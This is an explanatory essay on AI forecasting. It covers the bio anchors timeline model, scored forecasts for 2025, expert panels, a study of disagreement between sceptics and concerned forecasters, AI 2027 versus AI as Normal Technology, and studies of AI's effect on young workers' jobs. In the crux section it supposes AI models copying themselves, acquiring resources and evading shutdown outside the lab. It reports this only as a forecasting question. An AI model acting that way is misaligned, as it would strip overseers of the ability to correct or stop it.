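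Cotra took her rate mostly from a study of programs that classify images. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI, which nobody has built. If she had kept the 68% rate, the first row would have been 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for about 40% of the delay caused by this input. The rest came from the choice of AlexNet. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

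She had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that she expected many readers to change her numbers.

### What went wrong with the report?

Alexander thinks one badly estimated parameter ruined a good model. Davidson's version added a term for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into that version, it gave 2030, so the better numbers account for only 13 of the 23 years.

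A good model should also show which guesses most affect its result. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an apparently complicated model could depend mostly on one or two parameters, and noted in passing how little evidence supported the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain rates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he ran the model with his own inputs and concluded that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

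Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole structure because he didn't trust the anchors and expected somebody to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. A reply to Alexander posted online in 2026 expanded on the problem with the anchors. Multiplying rough guesses can work well because errors partly cancel. Five guesses each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of about five. But this fails if one guess has no connection to the answer. The reply's example was the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation took place in nematode worms.

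Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because the model's estimates barely change when it uses only the human brain as an anchor, with a horizon of hours to days. This answers the objection about worms, but not Yudkowsky's doubt about whether brains are a guide at all, since the remaining anchor is a brain.

They also disagree about whether the new way of building AI has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. According to the online reply, this is the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, while Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Nobody had said in advance how big a change would have to be to count, so it is hard to say which side is right.

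Other critics suspect that the inputs were skewed towards a respectable answer. They could be right, but the evidence is weak. The skew wouldn't require dishonesty, because an institution can give the job to a sincere person who won't reach an alarming conclusion. The errors all pointed the same way, and Cotra adjusted the crucial rate towards later dates. But three independent errors will all point the same way one time in four, and Cotra drew attention to the weakest part of her argument, which someone protecting a respectable answer would be unlikely to do.

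All of these diagnoses assume that the forecast failed, but its central date is still a quarter of a century away. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that alone would not show that Cotra was poorly calibrated, because she gave it slightly less than a 10% chance. Only her growth rates have been tested against events. After five years at 3.6-fold a year, effective compute should have grown about 600-fold, but at 10.7-fold a year it would have grown about 140,000-fold. Nobody has tested the twelve orders of magnitude, and the corrected date of 2030 depends on them as much as Cotra's date did.

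### Forecasts for 2025

A forecast that resolves within a year avoids this problem. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of the year, and Epoch AI later analysed the answers. The 421 participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

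Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome four times out of five.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
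| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of the accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was right because it included both groups.

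The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The participants were more excited about AI than almost anybody, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

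Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy well. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so nobody could score that question.

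### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a more systematic project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers), members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists whose scored forecasts have been unusually accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to trust would still leave a great deal of uncertainty.

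In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

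The score is weak evidence by itself because, as a reader pointed out, it represents 5 problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least 5 out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best result from any model on a changing set of problems, so one lucky result can decide the outcome.

A later survey adds some support. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected 8 hours by 2030. If 80% horizons keep growing at the rates METR has found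 for 50% horizons since 2019 or since 2023, they will reach 8 hours six to nine months after the Claude Mythos Preview measurement.

The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

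People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey leave out the condition. Someone who held the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), and that chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The question also concerns what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out that the institute had reported another question of this type as if it had asked directly about AI progress. The institute corrected the wording but said its main findings stood.

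Alexander's statement that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" is far from a consensus. The panel's dates are close to Cotra's, although it uses a different definition.

### How much a record proves

The institute also has older forecasts, from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that have resolved. Superforecasters had given the eventual results on three tests of language models probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Domain experts did better, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

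If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four events happening. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If the events always happened or failed to happen together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43. The actual implied chance is somewhere between these figures, so the record shows that the superforecasters were seriously wrong about AI progress, but not that they were wrong on the scale of 1 in 32,000.

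The benchmarks in the 2025 survey were also correlated. Five errors with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair provide only about as much evidence as one and a half independent errors on whether a group's forecasts are generally too high or too low. The intervals have a similar weakness because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so a surprise on Cybench counted against dozens of people at once.

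Forecasters do not underestimate all technology. In the 2022 tournament, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Even on AI, the direction of error depends on who is forecasting, since AI Digest's readers were much closer on benchmarks than the superforecasters of 2022.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to settle than forecasts about the more important questions about society, because a program produces the score. A company can also abolish the category being forecast. Benchmarks can change too. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks halfway through 2025, so its scores from the start and end of that year are not strictly comparable.

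Judging a forecasting record also requires a baseline for comparison. Individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple extension of existing trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that even the median beat this baseline.

Forecasting skill does last over moderate periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, though 300 days is still far short of 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises a similar question about AI forecasters, which now match the best people on ordinary questions but have yet to prove themselves on other kinds.

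In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In 2025, Epoch AI likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Someone can accurately predict next year's benchmark scores and still expect AGI to take decades, because she thinks the tests leave out most of what matters in real work. Cotra came third out of 421 in that survey. Her skill at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is now well documented, but it is little help in judging her estimate of what it would take to train a transformative model.

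## Opposed AI forecasters who searched for the evidence that divides them

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters who disagreed about catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not move each other much, despite having four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. Two groups of opposed forecasters have since looked instead for near-term cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts.

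### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute made the first attempt in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), define such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

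The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes.

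The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one omission. Sceptics had stressed that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group had replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The sceptics left out this reply when they summarised the case for worry.

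Another commenter thought that an argument can't be very good if it leaves such accurate forecasters unmoved. Their reaction is weaker evidence than it would be if the institute had picked the sceptics at random, because it picked people who had already spent months in the tournament and whose forecasts had stayed below 1%. Small changes of mind are also common when scholars work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

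### What a crux is worth

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on each of the other four. They estimated how likely each event was and then made a conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe if the event happened.

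The organisers worked out the probability of catastrophe without the event from the other numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two conditional forecasts have to average 20%, so the other one is

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

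The question is useful to Alice because both answers are reasonably likely and both would change her estimate. A question about an event that would triple her estimate but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is much less useful. The organisers measured usefulness on a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They compared it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's question has about 2% of that value, which is close to the best that the median concerned participant got from any question about events before 2030.

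For each group, the most informative of these questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group wanted to know whether three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. This may be sensible, since people they trust would probably change their minds only after learning something important, but it leaves open what they would have learned.

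Some popular topics were worthless as cruxes. For the median member of each group, it made no difference whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### One-twentieth of the gap

A question can inform two people without bringing them closer, so the organisers also calculated how much each answer would change the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. It promised the largest reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. The median pair, under invented names, gave these forecasts:

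| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To calculate the expected gap, the organisers used a probability of about 22% for the finding, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's. Weighting the last two gaps by this probability gives about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure probably differs slightly from 21.7 because they used a logarithmic scale. The crux with the second-largest effect was a hundredfold fall within one month in the computation needed for leading performance in a major field of AI. It was expected to close only 1.4% of the median pair's gap.

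Even the 5% depends on the compromise. Yael can't rationally expect her own belief to move in a particular direction, so by her probabilities the gap will stay at 22.7 points on average. By Blake's, it will shrink by 1.8 points, because he thinks evaluators will probably find no dangerous abilities by 2030 and she will lower her estimate a little.

By the same arithmetic, the expected gap between two people can grow when the event would be good news. Riley, at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley would drop to 15%, and if they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic close to zero, gave the halving a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way. With a compromise probability of about 5% for the halving, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

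Participants also disagreed about what the evaluators' finding would mean. Some of the concerned group would become more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would become less worried because the tests would have caught the danger in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely".

Because the study had 22 participants, the exact ranking of the questions is uncertain, and only a few questions stayed near the top when the organisers allowed for chance. The study shows that no single question it tested would close much of the gap between the two sides. It doesn't show how much closer several of the events together would bring them, because no one forecast what they would think in that case.

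### Closer over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

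The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or drag human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a broader set of harms. It is hard to say how much the longer period contributed, because the question changed both the period and the harms. They also asked about a disaster by 2100 somewhat milder than extinction, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's 32%. That suggests the period matters a good deal, although the thousand-year question also included a fall in well-being, which is milder still.

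The remaining disagreement seems to come from different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. A commenter on the institute's summary replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because no precedent exists. That explains why the concerned group relies on theory, but it doesn't make long theoretical arguments about the future more reliable.

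### Two accounts of the next decades

The second attempt began with two works published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

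The case for *AI 2027* rests on feedback. AI helps researchers build better AI, which helps them more. The obvious objection is that researchers do more than write code, and whatever AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. METR (2026) puts this into a simple economic model:

research speed-up = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increases, and β is the share of researchers' time spent coding. If coding was half of their work and nothing else gets faster, producing eight times as much code speeds up research by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

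This model assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce ideas or experiments with more code. If every project needs fixed amounts of code and of ideas or experiments, coding eight times faster makes research only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could at most double its speed. Under either assumption, the limit disappears if AI also learns to choose and interpret experiments. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore expect steady progress until AI can do the whole job and very fast progress afterwards.

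Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacle lies outside the laboratory. An AI that could replace people in any job would have to learn from doing real jobs, and faster research can't speed up that experience. A hospital, for example, won't let a model prescribe drugs just because it did well on a test. It will want to try the model on a few wards first, and that trial will take months however fast the research moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In the long run, they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, and leave people to control the systems and decide how to use them.

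This argument is persuasive for hospitals but weaker for AI research, where a company can try a new training method on its own computers and adopt it the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the improved model would still lack data from the outside world. Neither side can yet show how much that data matters.

### A workshop that failed to find a disagreement

In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised that they couldn't find any. That November they and their co-authors published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

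The forecasters all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 it might do so on every benchmark in the technical reports for that year's leading models. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also expected that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025.

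The benchmark forecast already looks likely to prove correct. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research. In August 2026, *AI 2027* cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. The other shared forecasts concern 2029, so nobody can score them yet.

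A correct forecast doesn't help decide between two views if both sides made it. If each side gave an 80% chance that AI would master these benchmarks by 2028, the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone undecided between the two should stay undecided. Similarly, the past data on METR's chart doesn't help decide between the growth curves fitted to it, because the curves match over that period.

The two sides also interpret high benchmark scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure real work badly, so a model that solves SWE-bench problems better than any person might still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* acknowledges a gap between benchmark performance and real work but argues that it is smaller, and treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

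The two sides agree on policy despite their long-run dispute. Both want independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers, and would keep current AI from controlling critical systems. They also think governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret, although only one side considers such progress likely.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for its authors to grade it. In early 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule, although the leading American companies were closer together than predicted.

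The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories, such as computing power and benchmark scores, and then across them. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight. That is reasonable, but a critic could also defend weighting every prediction equally.

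The authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was far behind the other measures, at 17% of the forecast. The feedback in their scenario depends on this quantity more than on any other. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says the figure is so low partly because its authors now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had AI making research 10% faster at the start of a year and 50% faster at the end. The forecasters later decide that the true figures were 0% and 20%. Measured from the scenario's starting point, AI gained 10 of the predicted 40 points, or 25%. Measured from the corrected starting point, it gained 20 points, or 50%. The second figure is a better guide to the rate of change, but the forecasters accept that AI is still well below the level they predicted.

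Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests a different explanation. When AI takes over one part of research, another becomes the bottleneck, so benchmark scores and computing power can rise quickly while research speeds up only a little. A reader of the grading raised a similar doubt, pointing out that software engineering involves much more than completing separate coding tasks. Both explanations could be true, since the authors' explanation concerns why the measured pace was so low and the critics' concerns why the speed-up might stay small. One year's figure isn't enough to tell which matters more.

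By August 2026 the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. This grade is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because they had dropped some older predictions and begun to estimate the research speed-up separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. They said their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen. Their scenario for mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, also does not seem to have happened.

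### How the authors' dates have moved

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the forecasters complained in January 2026 that the press had misreported them, and they said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Their published medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared, and those medians have since moved in both directions.

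| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2030s | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount | |

The automated coder is a lesser milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second and third rows therefore don't show a change of mind.

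The authors attributed the delay in 2025 to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of that delay, partly because it switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, which has a steeper recent trend.

In August 2026 they moved their dates slightly earlier again, but they changed their method more. They no longer trusted time horizons as their only guide, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so they added two methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding.

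In its simple form, the favourite method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other inputs that the AI Futures Project discusses give different dates:

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to reach 20 | Arrival |
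|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |

The speed-up of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees. The two lowest figures are the ends of the range in a METR study. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The shorter doubling time also relies on surveys at Anthropic, where the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Part of the increase may come from comparing different people and different averages.

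All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the dates are not independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the simple version's results before he set his inputs for the full one. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the dates they already believed.

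Lifland still adds time for mistakes he can't identify. An earlier version of the model had predicted a slightly stronger milestone for December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

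The authors also specified in August that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts left this unclear, so some of the change between dates may reflect a change in the question. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to score, because if governments or companies slow AI down and the automated coder comes late, nobody will know for certain whether the authors were wrong.

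### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have named some evidence that would count against their view. They accept that it has failed or is no longer useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They have also written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

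*AI 2027* would need different dates if coding stopped speeding up so quickly. If the doubling time were 12 months instead of 5, Kokotajlo's other estimates would put the automated coder in late 2030. Halstead thinks such a slowdown is plausible if companies can't trust AI enough to give it more work.

The speed of AI research is therefore the closest thing the two sides have to a shared crux, but a moderate increase would not settle much, because both expect research to accelerate somewhat while people remain the bottleneck. By METR's formula, making coding alone 20 times as fast would make research only about 4.5 times as fast if coding is half the work. To separate the two views, someone would have to measure whether the rest of the work is also getting faster, and whether that makes AI more useful outside the companies that build it. The two sides said in their joint essay that they were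 working together on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict.

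## What AI is doing to jobs and economic growth

Economists disagree about whether AI has already changed the economy, though payrolls and surveys that record who has a job should make this easier to settle than when AI will automate research. Some think AI is keeping young Americans out of office work, while others see no effect yet or blame remote work. On growth, two sets of economists put different numbers into the same formula and got answers that differed by a factor of ten.

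### The payroll study

In August 2025, three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported that young workers in jobs exposed to AI were doing worse. A year later, they extended the results to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Their data come from the payroll company ADP, follow the same firms from January 2021, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

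Their main measure of exposure comes from earlier research that used GPT-4 to rate how much a language model could speed up each task in an occupation. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service agents, with people of the same age in the other three.

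Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Exposed employment therefore ended about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap between employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell only 1.9%. Anyone who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. If both groups start at 100 and five people switch, the exposed group falls to 95 and the other rises to 105, which is a 9.5% gap even though nobody is out of work.

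The gap has also grown by a different amount than the headlines imply. The 16% that KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) still quoted in August 2026 came from a regression that adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring. By the simpler measure behind the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

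Two details fit an AI explanation. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to take over tasks rather than to help with them. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score, and this association shrank with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their findings descriptive and say they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused.

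### Studies that seem to contradict it

Three other projects are often cited against the Stanford study, but all four measured different things. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work better explains the fall in junior hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether Americans are changing occupations unusually fast, and its co-authors summarised the results for Brookings in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

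| Study | Data | Outcome | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls of ADP's clients, to June 2026 | Number of workers aged 22–25 | Same age, less exposed occupations | 19% gap, cause unproven |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, to August 2026 | Unemployment among recent graduates | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |
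| Lambert and Schindler | Résumés and job advertisements in four countries, 2017–2025 | Junior share of hires, and of advertisements asking for little experience | Occupations and firms less exposed to AI or to remote work | Remote work predicts the fall better |
| Yale Budget Lab | Household survey, 33 months after ChatGPT | Mix of occupations among all workers | The same time after computers and the internet arrived | No unusual change |

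The Yale result conflicts least with the payroll data. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations had changed about as much since ChatGPT's release as it did after 1984 and 1996, which Yale's Budget Lab uses as the starting dates for computers and the internet. The mix also changed about as much in a benchmark period that began in 2016 and followed no new technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found no widespread displacement.

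The Yale Budget Lab's measure is good evidence against mass displacement, but it could easily miss what happened to young workers. In the payroll sample, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 11% in exposed occupations and rose 10% in the others, so the exposed share of their jobs went from about 57% in 2022 to about 52% in 2026. This 5-point shift moves the overall split by at most half a point, because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

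Fairlie and Wu studied the right group, recent graduates, but measured a different outcome, unemployment. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. They got the same result after adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop widens the gap in the payroll data without being unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) provides some evidence of such moves. It gives each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates usually take. The version the Census Bureau released in September 2026 reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed new graduates, partly because they moved to lower-paying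 sectors.

The household survey may also be too small to detect the effect. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates and 5.7% were unemployed, sampling error alone would be about 1.4 points either way. The 1.9% fall in young people's employment at ADP's clients would be hard to distinguish from that error, even if everyone affected became unemployed.

Comparing young graduates with young non-graduates will hide part of AI's effect if AI harms both groups. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not to blame for rising unemployment among young graduates, since unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same split between exposed and less exposed jobs in occupations where few workers have degrees, such as customer service.

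### How far the payroll gap extends beyond ADP

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer and employ more people in occupations exposed to AI, so they don't represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their ADP data against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. At ADP's clients, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

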